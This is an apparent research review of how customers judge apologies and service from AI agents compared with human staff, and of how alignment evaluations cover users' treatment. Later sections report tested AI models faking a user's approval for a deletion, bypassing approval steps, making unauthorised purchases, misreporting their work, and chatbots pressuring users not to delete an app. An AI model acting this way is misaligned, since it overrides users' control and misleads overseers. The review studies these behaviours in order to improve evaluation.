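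There were three kinds of apology. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry." An explanatory apology added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged how the mistake might have affected Alice. When the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, for example, its explanation was that it hadn't accounted for the time zone, and its empathic apology mentioned the confusion and inconvenience. The same correction followed every apology, so participants' choices depended only on the wording.

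Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies to empathic ones, and both to rote ones. But the order depended on the mistake:

| Chatbot's mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory preferred to empathic, and empathic to rote |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving | Empathic preferred to both of the others |
| Inventing a research paper | No clear preference |

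About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they liked getting an explanation. In the case of the biased career advice, however, the chatbot explained that its assumption reflected stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse. An explanation can apparently make an apology worse if it seems to shift the blame.

Some participants found the empathic apologies patronising or fake, and 61% of those who chose a rote apology did so because it was short. Participants who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose empathy, but so were those who thought chatbots had little capacity to think or feel. So it seems people can want a chatbot to acknowledge the harm without believing that it is sorry.

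These results suggest that treatment matters even when the outcome is identical and the agent is a machine, but they don't show how much. People forced to choose between two apologies may pick one they like only slightly better, and the study didn't measure how satisfied they would be. Every conversation also ended with a successful correction and a happy Alice. An empathic apology for a refund that still hasn't arrived could be more annoying than a short one. Gelbrich and Roschk similarly warn that customers who expect compensation from human staff and get only an apology may feel mocked.

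### Complaints handled by language models

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* tests whole conversations instead of single apologies. Its 2,500 cases are based on public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services on the social network X. A language model played each customer, starting with a short complaint and revealing more only as the conversation went on, so the agent had to find out what had happened. Another model then scored the agent from 1 to 5 on each kind of justice.

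All seven models tested did better on the outcome than on treatment or process. The scores for four of them, averaged across the five industries, were:

| Agent | Outcome | Treatment | Process | Customers who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.00 | 3.54 | 3.40 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 3.94 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.43 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.87 | 2.24 | 2.19 | 43% |

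One reason may be that the agents tried to settle complaints with money before they understood them. Qwen3-32B offered compensation in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19% of the relevant details. It also offered more money on average than any other model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually waited at least one more turn, spent less and got higher scores for all three kinds of justice. When agents received the customer's full story at the start, all three scores improved.

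Giving GPT-5 written procedures for handling complaints also raised its treatment score from 3.17 to 3.86 and its process score from 3.35 to 3.83. Its outcome score rose less, from 3.83 to 4.07, and the average compensation it offered hardly changed. Developers can therefore fix at least some poor treatment with better instructions. In *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, Hill, Owen and Hough (2026) also got better apologies from a chatbot by giving it instructions, but they compared only four conversations with the instructions and four without, and only language models rated the replies.

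The gap between outcome and treatment scores is harder to interpret. The two scores follow different rules, so a 4 for outcome and a 3 for treatment needn't mean that the agent did worse on treatment. The study also has no scores for human staff to compare them with. The model judge ranked conversations much as people did, with correlations of about 0.8 for each kind of justice on a sample of 200, but those people were also outside readers. And since the agents had no access to a company's systems, the outcome score measures whether they offered a suitable remedy, not whether they delivered it.

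### Whether the human findings apply to AI agents

The idea that customers judge treatment separately from the result probably applies to AI agents, since people preferred some chatbot apologies to others when the correction was the same. Ashktorab and colleagues also cite earlier work on robots and other interactive systems, with findings similar to those of the meta-analyses. In that work, an apology with an explanation did more for trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, but compensation may have produced more immediate satisfaction.

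The sizes of the effects may not carry over to AI agents. Customers may rate a machine lower because it is a machine, and they may take a rude or careless reply less personally from software than from an employee. Apologies could also lose value because chatbots apologise all the time. By contrast, Gelbrich and Roschk cite a 2003 survey in which only 5% of people who complained said they had received an apology.

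The largest gap in the evidence is that neither the apology experiment nor the simulation measured overall satisfaction, the outcome for which treatment mattered most in the human studies. Participants in the apology experiment judged a fictional user's conversation, and each simulated customer complained once and never had to decide whether to use the company again.

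## How people judge the same outcome when it comes from a machine

In the apology experiment, every chatbot gave the same correction and only the wording changed. Other experiments keep the result and the wording the same and change only who people think they are dealing with. If an airline moves a passenger to the right flight and sends her a polite confirmation, a checker gives the same verdict whether an employee or an AI agent wrote it. If her rating depends on who she thinks wrote it, it reflects something that task success doesn't measure.

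### Good and bad news from an algorithm

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reported ten studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects them, for instance when they apply for a loan. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person. After a rejection, it made less difference who had decided. Managers had not expected this pattern.

Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, gives an explanation in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*. People find it easier to take credit for an acceptance when it comes from a person. After a rejection, they protect their self-worth by blaming the decision-maker, which they can do whether it is a person or an algorithm.

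Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found a similar pattern with product and service offers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in an online guide to marketing research. Customers responded better to a disappointing offer if it came from an AI agent, and to an unexpectedly good one if it came from a person. They seemed to think the AI had weaker intentions, so they blamed it less and credited it less.

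This pattern could weaken the relationship between outcomes and satisfaction. If customers took the same amount off every rating for an AI agent, its average would fall, but the gap between good and bad outcomes would stay the same. If they take more off for good outcomes, the gap shrinks, as in these invented ratings out of 7:

| | Outcome the customer wanted | Outcome the customer didn't want | Gap |
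|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AI agent | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

An agent can succeed at its task and still give the user an unwanted outcome, such as when it correctly refuses a refund. The customer may resent the refusal less than if a person had made it.

### What customers think the company is up to

In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to deal with a human or a bot in ordinary transactions, in settings such as coffee shops, hotel booking and phone services (University of Alberta, *Service bots turn off customers*, 2023). In some cases, the researchers told participants that a chatbot was a person. This changed only what the customer believed, avoiding the many small differences there can be between a real employee and a real bot.

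People rated identical service lower when they thought a bot had provided it, mainly because they believed the company had automated to cut costs at their expense. They were also less willing to use the company or recommend it.

The difference disappeared when the company passed on some of its savings as a discount. This fits the idea that customers object to the company's motive, but they might still resent the automation and feel that the lower price makes up for it. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to offer the same discount with human service, or explain the company's motive without changing the price.

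In another experiment, the bot was much faster than the employee and answered every question, and customers rated it higher. The bot label therefore doesn't limit how satisfied customers can be. But this bot gave better service, so the result doesn't show that customers had stopped caring who served them.

The American Marketing Association's *The Disconnect Between Service Robots and Corporate Social Responsibility* reports that consumers often take service robots as a sign that a company is after profit, which gives the motive explanation some further support. The robots did more damage to brands whose charitable work closely matched their image, such as a hotel chain that helps homeless people.

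### Feeling heard by a machine

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that could be true or false. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human-written ones, but the same reply made them feel less heard if they thought it came from an AI.

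*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that AI and human replies made people feel equally heard when the experiment labeled them accurately. The AI's better writing therefore roughly offset the penalty for its label. A company that compared only the final ratings would conclude that its agent wrote about as well as its staff, even though the agent wrote better.

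Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the experiments that labelled replies as human or AI, an AI wrote all of them. In one, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds for a reply they believed either an AI or another participant was writing. Those who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations, and felt more warmth and trust between themselves and the writer, by 0.43 standard deviations.

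These differences are modest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 60% of the time a randomly chosen person who believed the writer was human would give a higher empathy rating than one who believed it was an AI, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated this experiment at Stanford with 272 participants and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The difference in empathy was 0.47, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.71, so the true difference may be no larger than in the original. People who thought an AI had replied gave clearly lower ratings for sharing their feelings and caring about them. The difference in ratings for understanding them was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = .078).

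The label also affects how people judge practical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people read the same medical advice, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. People who saw the doctor label rated the advice as more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than those who saw the AI label, though both groups found it equally easy to understand. Advice labeled as coming from a doctor working with an AI was rated no better than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone.

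### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's answer

People can also prefer a human source and still like the AI's replies more. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine a series of events, such as a parent's death, and for each one to choose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI". The labels were always true. Participants then read and rated a reply from the deck they had chosen.

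| | Chose the human deck | How much higher they rated AI replies (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with replies from student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Study 2, with the same kind of replies | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| Study 3, with replies selected for quality | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |

Much of the AI's large advantage in the first two studies came from weak human replies. In the third study, trained crisis responders wrote some of the human replies, and the AI's advantage was much smaller. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen to see, so the comparison is less reliable than one with random assignment.

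Even so, the two columns measure different things. A survey at the end of a chat records what people thought of an agent's answers, but not whether they would have preferred a person. It also misses anyone who refused to use the agent.

### The size of the penalty, and whether it is shrinking

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies that compared service by people with service by robots, chatbots or algorithms. The average correlation was −0.127, where a negative number means customers responded less favourably to the machine. For chatbots it was −0.122.

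The penalty was much larger when customers judged the chatbot than when they judged the company. For a sense of scale, suppose that 75 out of 100 customers would give a favourable opinion after dealing with a person. If opinions follow a bell curve, these correlations imply the following for a chatbot:

| What customers judged | Correlation | Favourable opinions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example how far they trusted it | −0.237 | 57 |
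| The company, for example how satisfied they were with it | −0.060 | 71 |

A company will therefore find a larger penalty if it asks "How was our chatbot?" than if it asks "How satisfied are you with us?" Most of the participants had only read about or taken part in a single encounter, so their satisfaction with the company is not a good measure of overall satisfaction.

Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers may be sceptical of machines but end up choosing or buying from them as they would from people. For chatbots, there is too little data on behaviour towards the company to support this. The average correlation is −0.059, almost the same as for opinions of the company, and it comes from only seven results. Its interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.2, so the penalty could be zero or quite large.

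Their analysis is also consistent with the experiments on acceptances and rejections. The penalty for chatbots was smaller when the outcome was bad for the customer (p = .006), and the estimated reduction was large enough to cancel the average penalty. Bad outcomes included service failures and disappointing results as well as refusals.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 results from more than 76,000 people and found an average penalty of 0.21 standard deviations. The penalty was smaller in more realistic studies. About 70% of the studies that Gelbrich and colleagues used asked people to respond to a described scenario, so the penalty in real customer service is probably smaller than these averages suggest.

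The penalty also seems to be shrinking, at least for some judgements. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI had become less negative over two decades, and that in the most recent years the penalty was close to zero for judgements such as competence. Gelbrich and colleagues found a smaller penalty in later studies of chatbots and algorithms but no clear change for robots. *From Tools to Agents*, another meta-analysis, reports that people's reluctance to accept AI is small and decreasing.

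These trends come from comparing different studies from different years. The machines and the research methods changed over that time, as did people's familiarity with machines, so the trends can't show that any particular customer gets used to agents. The studies in the *Automated Versus Human Agents* analysis end in June 2023, before agents that carry out whole tasks became common. The Stanford replication, from late 2025, gives no sign that the penalty for empathy is disappearing.

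### Three explanations

Customers might object to the company's motive, doubt that a machine can understand their case, or miss being recognised by another person. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When the penalty should be largest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's motive | Customers see no benefit to themselves from the automation | Sharing the savings or providing clearly better service |
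| Doubt about understanding | The case is unusual | Evidence that the agent handles such cases well |
| Loss of recognition | The customer gets good news or wants sympathy | Contact with a person |

The company's motive can't fully explain the penalty. The penalty still appeared among participants who described an emotional experience, and they thought the alternative to an AI was another participant, so no company stood to save money by replacing staff. The motive explanation also suggests that customers' ratings of the company should fall most, but their ratings of the chatbot fall more. This comparison isn't decisive, because opinions of a company depend on many other things and one chat may not change them much.

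Doubt about understanding fits the lower reliability ratings for medical advice. It also fits the shrinking penalty for competence, because people should worry less about competence as they see machines do more. It fits the Stanford result less well, because the penalty there was smallest for understanding. It also has trouble explaining reactions to rejection, since people who think an algorithm has overlooked their circumstances should be especially annoyed when it turns them down. Gelbrich and colleagues suggest that people instead take a rejection less personally because they assume the machine ignored what was particular to them.

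Recognition explains the difference between acceptances and rejections more directly. It would also explain why, in the empathy research that Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* describes, some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered at once. If people care about what another person thinks of them, they should also sometimes prefer a machine. In the *Automated Versus Human Agents* data, the chatbot penalty was smaller in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment (p = .007).

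But recognition doesn't explain why a discount removes the penalty in a coffee shop. The three causes probably matter in different kinds of service. A customer changing a flight is unlikely to want recognition, but might well suspect the airline of replacing staff to save money. Someone complaining about humiliating treatment at the gate may want a person to admit the treatment was wrong.

### A bot that offers a person at any time

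Suppose the airline adds a button that connects customers to an employee whenever they like, but leaves the agent otherwise unchanged, and most customers never press the button. If customers penalize the agent because of the company's motive for automating, the button should raise ratings even among those who don't use it, because it costs the airline money and shows that it hasn't automated purely to save on staff. A button that leads to a two-hour queue would lower ratings once customers found out about the wait.

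If customers doubt that the agent can understand them, the button should mainly help those with unusual problems, who can use it if the agent misunderstands them. If they miss being recognised by a person, the button should do little for anyone who stays with the agent. Only talking to a person would help, and even that might not if the employee seems to be pasting in AI-written text. Rubin and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to replies presented as coming from a human when they suspected that an AI had helped.

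The medical advice experiment is only a partial test. Telling readers that a doctor had helped write the answers didn't improve ratings, but readers couldn't contact the doctor, so the experiment didn't test the effect of being able to ask a person to change an answer.

A proper test would give customers the same conversations and outcomes, randomly decide who sees the button, and compare everyone who sees it with everyone who doesn't. Comparing people who press it with people who don't would be misleading, because those who press it are more likely to have a problem the agent couldn't solve.

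Customers might also dislike the button because they expect the agent to waste their time before handing them over. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) describes an experiment that can separate this from a dislike of machines. Participants choose between waiting for a server who always solves the problem and going straight to one that sometimes fails, in which case they must wait for another server. In one version they know the first option is a person and the second is a bot. In another they know only the waiting times and the chance of failure. If people avoid the second option equally often in both versions, they dislike the risk of a transfer rather than the bot itself.

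For example, if the wait for a person is always ten minutes and the bot fails 30% of the time, the average wait with the bot is 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes. Some people may still prefer a guaranteed ten-minute wait to the risk of explaining everything twice. Having to repeat themselves is a problem with the process, like the five transfers in the refund example, and better service design could reduce it without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

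### Klarna's return to offering people

Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, automated customer service and then shifted its emphasis back toward human staff. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that the company stopped hiring for more than a year while it developed its AI. Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All In on AI* recounts that in 2024 Klarna claimed its AI had handled two thirds of customer service conversations within a month of launch and was doing the work of 700 agents.

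In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (also reported by Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a system that let people log in and answer customers remotely. "There will be always a human if you want," he said in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

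Klarna kept its AI, however, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first". It had also kept using people, outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents whom it hoped to eventually replace with the new remote staff. About a week after the spokesperson's statement, Kantrowitz (2025) reported that Siemiatkowski thought the headlines about a retreat were wrong and that Klarna was giving its AI more tasks. In June, he presented human support as a VIP service (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*).

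The case can't prove that customers penalised the AI for being a machine. "Lower quality" could mean that the AI gave more wrong answers, which would be ordinary task failure. It could also mean that the AI solved problems but treated people badly, or that customers disliked getting even good service from software. To show which explanation is right, Klarna would need to publish success rates and customer ratings for similar requests handled by people and by the AI. Chief executives also use public remarks to reassure customers and investors.

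The case does show that a company with a strong interest in automation thought it worth promising customers access to a person. Siemiatkowski called the promise critical "from a brand perspective", which suggests he expected it to matter even to customers who would never use it. The motive explanation also predicts this. The promise would be a weaker signal if only VIP customers could count on reaching someone.

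### Whether an evaluator should ignore the penalty

One could argue that customers' dislike of machines doesn't belong in an evaluation of an AI agent. If two customers get the same refund in the same words and one is less happy because she thinks a machine sent it, the developer has done nothing wrong and can't fix this by improving the agent. Similarly, an employer wouldn't lower a cashier's performance score because some customers dislike people from her country. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results and attributed customers' less favourable responses to a "prejudicial bias".

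Because the penalty depends on what customers believe, a company could avoid it by letting them think the agent is a person. An evaluator who counted the penalty against the agent would give the company a reason to deceive its customers.

But customers also learn something about the service from the label. Companies sometimes automate to save money even when this makes the service worse for customers. An employee may be able to make an exception, or pass a complaint to someone who can, while some agents can do neither. A customer who received the right refund may still reasonably care about this, because the agent may be wrong next time. Transcripts from two airlines can be identical even if only one of them lets customers appeal.

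The psychologist Anat Perry, one of the researchers on the empathy studies, argues that we learn how someone regards us from their kind words, but not when an AI says the same words (*Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs*, 2026). On this view, people who value an AI's kind words less are responding to a real difference.

This defence doesn't cover every case. Medical advice is no less accurate because a reader thinks an AI wrote it, and someone who knew it was correct would have no good reason to trust it less. Most readers can't check, though, so they may be relying on a general belief about AI, which could be reasonable or out of date. Giving people better information is one way to distinguish such a belief from a fixed dislike. In the meta-analysis that attributed the penalty to prejudice, customers responded less negatively when companies told them how well the AI performed, so at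 least part of the penalty seems to change with evidence.

An evaluator can therefore leave the AI label out of an agent's score and still count the things it stands for, such as whether a customer can reach a person and whether that person can change the decision. When every agent in a comparison is openly an AI, the general penalty applies to all of them and can't explain much of the difference between their average ratings. The agents may still differ in the access to a person they offer and in that person's authority, and an evaluator can check both without asking anyone how they feel about machines.

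## What alignment evaluations leave out about how users are treated

Relational dimensions are the aspects of how an agent treats the user that are separate from the result, such as whether the user can reach a person. Alignment evaluations test whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend, for example without deceiving them or exceeding its permissions. They cover some of these dimensions well and others hardly at all.

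### Eight kinds of treatment

The research on effort, complaints and automation suggests eight dimensions worth checking:

| Dimension | What the agent does | What the user might feel |
|---|---|---|
| Taking up the request as made | Acts on what the person asked for, including any conditions | "It understood what I wanted." |
| Effort imposed | Avoids questions and repetition that the task doesn't need | "That was easy." |
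| Voice and control | Lets the person object, choose, or approve an action before it happens | "I had a say." |
| Explanation | Gives the reason for a decision or charge | "I can see why." |
| Truthful account | Reports accurately what it did, didn't do and couldn't confirm | "I know where I stand." |
| Respectful manner | Doesn't insult, lecture or talk down to the person | "It respected me." |
| Owning and repairing errors | Admits its own mistakes and fixes their effects | "It put things right." |
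| Access to a person | Connects the user to someone who can change the decision | "I could get help if I needed it." |

The middle column describes the agent's conduct, which an evaluator can check by reading the transcript, comparing it with a log of the agent's actions, or asking for a person and seeing whether one answers. The right-hand column describes feelings, which only the user can report. Conduct and feelings can differ in the same conversation. A customer who hears that her refund is on its way may feel she knows where she stands, even if the agent never sent it. Another customer may resent a question that the agent needed to ask.

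Taking up the request is easy to confuse with task success, but the two differ when the task specification leaves out something the person said. The agent that left a job offer unsent failed the checker because it did what the older user had asked. Taking up the request also differs from giving the user control. An agent may understand that a customer wants a later flight but buy the ticket before she has seen the fee.

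Asking a question can help an agent understand a request correctly, but answering it takes effort from the user. If a customer has two bookings, the agent has to ask which one to change, but it doesn't have to ask for the same booking reference three times. A measure of user effort should therefore count only the work that the agent could have avoided.

An account of what happened can be true without explaining why, as in "I charged you $40." Owning an error also takes more than truthfulness, because an agent can accurately report that it changed the wrong booking and then leave the customer to fix it. A short, polite "no" is respectful enough, because a respectful manner doesn't require warmth, praise or agreement.

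Access to a person differs from voice because a customer can argue with an agent for an hour without reaching anyone who could overrule it. Access also depends mostly on the company that deploys the agent, since the agent can only offer a transfer if the company has employed someone to take it.

The eight dimensions are a working classification, meant to give evaluators separate things to look for. No statistical analysis has shown that there are exactly eight.

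### What agent benchmarks cover

Agent benchmarks cover more of the list than their pass rates show, but each covers a different part. A τ-bench task can require certain text in the agent's messages, so it could require the agent to give the reason for a fee. AppWorld-UL checks whether an agent gets approval before acting. PersonaCUABench recorded ignored requests and false reports, but its completion score doesn't count either one separately.

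The simulated complaints based on posts on X came closest to testing manner and process, because a model judge scored both. But those complaints were about a company's mistakes, such as a cancelled flight, so the study didn't test whether an agent admits its own mistakes. τ-bench gives agents a tool for transferring the customer to a person, but nobody takes over in the simulation, so the test can't show whether a person would have helped.

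*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 that were varied and of good quality. Another model then scored each reply, starting from 10 and deducting points for specific faults.

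Three of the six behaviours concern dimensions on the list. In one set of tests, the user leaves out crucial information and the model should ask for it. The model loses 4 points if its questions miss the most important gap. In another set, the user cares more about something unusual, such as palindromes, than about an ordinary benefit such as money, and the model should help the user act on that priority. Both sets test whether the model responds to the request as the person made it.

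The tests of "deferring important decisions" concern the user's control. In these tests, the user asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer. The model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. That means declining the request, so two dimensions on the list can conflict.

Most models rarely asked clarifying questions, and the average score was 24.2%. But the newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81%, so the average may be out of date. Each test consists of a single message and reply, so it can't show whether an agent keeps asking the same question or fixes a mistake after the user points it out.

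### What developers test

Developers commonly test models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but an honesty test may have little to do with customer service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It includes MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure, and a test made up of factual questions on 41 topics. A model could do well on both and still tell a customer that it had sent a refund when it hadn't.

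Anthropic's automated audit is more relevant to how users are treated. An investigator model runs about 4,100 sessions with the tested model, playing users and setting up tools, and a judge model scores each transcript on several dozen metrics. These include ignoring explicit constraints, falsely claiming to have completed a task, failing to disclose bad or lazy behaviour, and condescension. Mythos 5.1 ignored constraints and made false completion claims less often than earlier models, but it was slightly more prone than Claude Opus 5 to bypass a step that required human approval.

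Anthropic also monitors how its staff use its models. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and it made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. The deletion would have freed computing power for the user's experiment, so the model was still working on the user's task when it took away the user's control. Anthropic found cases of this general kind in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

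OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers false reports. One test tracks whether a model makes misleading claims about its coding work, such as reporting a check it didn't run. Another gives the model a task that needs a search tool, makes the tool unavailable, and tracks whether the model reports that it is missing. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims roughly four times as often as Astra and failed to report the missing tool roughly ten times as often.

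OpenAI tests control by giving agents deliberately difficult office tasks in which they might buy something or send a message without authorisation. The results depended on the instructions as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in 7.4% when given a policy listing the actions that needed the user's approval. For Astra, the figures were 6.8% and 4.3%. A company that writes poor instructions could therefore find that an agent behaves worse than its developer reported.

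An agent that asks for approval too often would create needless work for users. OpenAI added a test for unnecessary requests in its earlier system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and this test appears to measure part of the problem.

Sycophancy tests look for excessive praise or agreement. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main improvements. But an agent can become less flattering without becoming more respectful. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than the previous Sonnet model. But it also found slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" behaviour, a discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone, which tests for flattery alone would have missed.

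The table below compares these tests with the list. "Covered" means a metric directly measures the main conduct, and "partly" means it measures only one aspect or applies only in some settings. "Absent" refers only to the metrics in Anthropic's audit, the alignment tests in OpenAI's Astra card, and the six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench. The companies may test the conduct elsewhere.

| Dimension | Agent benchmarks | Sturgeon and colleagues | Anthropic's audit | OpenAI's tests |
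|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request as made | Partly: requests in users' own words | Partly: missing details, unusual priorities | Covered: ignored constraints, misread inputs | Partly: acting beyond what the user authorised |
| Effort imposed | Partly: number of turns or questions | Absent | Absent | Partly: unnecessary requests |
| Voice and control | Partly: approval in some tasks | Partly: major decisions | Covered: approval, user autonomy | Partly: approval before risky actions |
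| Explanation | Partly: required text | Absent | Partly: important omissions | Absent |
| Truthful account | Partly: misreported failures | Partly: claims to abilities it lacks | Covered: false completion claims | Covered: misleading reports of work |
| Respectful manner | Partly: simulated complaints | Absent | Covered: condescension, moralising | Partly: judgmental caveats |
| Owning and repairing errors | Partly: remedies for a company's mistakes | Absent | Partly: disclosure, not repair | Absent |
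| Access to a person | Partly: a transfer tool | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The comparison doesn't include Google's own evaluations, so it doesn't cover every large developer. The Anthropic and OpenAI cards date from September 2026, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several releases since then.

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish specifications of how their models should behave, Claude's constitution and the Model Spec, but these don't test whether the models follow them. Anthropic's audit does score actions that clearly violate the constitution, but that single score can't show which aspect of a user's treatment went wrong.

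Alignment evaluations give the least coverage to avoidable effort, error repair and access to a person. They cover other dimensions well, but Anthropic's judge scores nearly every transcript on every metric, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. The averages are useful for comparing models, as Anthropic explains, but they can't show how often an airline's agent would condescend to customers. The evaluations also don't link how a user was treated in each conversation to a checker's verdict on the task and the user's own rating, so they can't explain why a customer disliked a successful conversation.

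### The argument for including treatment

The argument that evaluations should cover more of the list has four steps:

1. Users have claims to certain treatment as well as to results.
2. An agent can violate those claims while the checker reports success.
3. Current evaluations don't detect such violations.
4. Current evaluations are therefore incomplete.

One could argue that users are entitled only to the result, and that everything else, including good treatment, is a preference they might give up for a lower price or a faster reply. This is plausible for some items on the list. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may want an immediate answer, even if the model has to guess at missing details. People also differ in how much explanation they want.

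A user's interest in a truthful account of what an agent did seems to be more than a preference. A customer who doesn't know whether she got her money back can't decide whether to complain, wait or dispute the charge. She also has more than a preference about whether an agent spends her money without permission. Users therefore have a stronger claim to truthfulness and control than to a pleasant tone or a long explanation.

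One could respond that an agent that treats a user badly hasn't really succeeded, and that the checker only needs better rules. For example, τ-bench could fail an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it, much as AppWorld-UL tests for approval.

Designers can include how users are treated in a task's success criteria, and this works for any requirement they anticipate. But people who propose this already agree that evaluations should measure treatment, and differ only on where to measure it. Combining the measurements can also make results harder to interpret. If a single pass-or-fail score covers both the refund and the tone of the reply, a company that sees a failure can't tell whether the customer lost her money or received a rude message. Separate scores would show which one happened.

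Current alignment evaluations detect some bad treatment of users. Anthropic and OpenAI both test for false reports, and Anthropic also tests for condescension. But these tests usually use different scenarios from those that measure task success, and evaluations rarely test whether an agent causes users needless effort, fails to repair its errors or leaves users unable to reach a person.

### Whether this is alignment or product quality

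Even if those gaps are real, they might belong in a product review rather than an alignment evaluation. Developers run alignment evaluations partly to test whether a system might deceive people, escape their control or cause serious harm. A tedious refund chat does none of these things. Including every source of annoyance in these evaluations would leave less time to test for more serious problems, and would group a badly designed chatbot with one that evades its operators.

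This objection is convincing for most kinds of avoidable effort, and for access to a person, which is largely a staffing decision. It is weaker for a truthful account of what the agent did. OpenAI tests for false reports partly because they make a model's actions harder to supervise. Ignoring a condition the user set and acting without approval are also small examples of an agent exceeding its authority. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, so newer models don't necessarily improve on this.

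*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason for evaluations to include how an AI affects its users. Developers usually treat people's goals as fixed and test whether the AI meets them. Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI can change what people want and how they judge what they get, so the AI affects the standard people use to evaluate it. "Socioaffective alignment" means taking this mutual influence into account.

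One danger is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. Flattery is one example. Another is when chatbots on the companion app Replika have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. None of this requires intent, because training on user approval can produce flattery as a side effect.

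If Kirk and colleagues are right, how an AI treats users can't always be separated from alignment as a matter of product quality, because it affects their ability to notice and correct the AI's faults. But the argument applies mainly to lasting relationships. They describe a relationship as close when each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side is easy to replace, and past contact influences what happens next. A single chat about a refund has few of these features. The argument would apply better to a personal assistant that had booked someone's travel for years and learned which appeals they found hard to resist.

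A user's feelings may be a poor measure of how well an AI treats her. If the AI can influence how she judges it, she may feel well treated because of conduct that harms her.

The argument for inclusion therefore supports putting truthfulness, respect for the user's instructions and control in alignment evaluations. Avoidable effort and access to a person fit better in an evaluation of the whole service, including the company's instructions and staff. Anthropic's alignment assessment already covers warmth and condescension as well as serious dangers, so testing for manner would not be new, although that doesn't settle where these metrics belong.

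### Whether there are really eight things to measure

In the GAUGE study, human readers rated satisfaction, respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and whether they would return. Bodhwani and colleagues found correlations of 0.61 to 0.97 between pairs of these ratings. They concluded that the readers were mostly reporting one general impression, that the interaction "felt good", rather than five separate judgments.

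A correlation of 0.97 means that two questions rank the conversations in nearly the same order, so asking both adds almost nothing. At 0.61, the two rankings share only about 37% of their variation, so the readers did distinguish between the questions to some extent. They also rated respect higher than satisfaction, with averages of 5.26 and 3.88 out of 7. Correlations don't reflect this difference in averages, because they only measure whether the same conversations get higher ratings on both questions.

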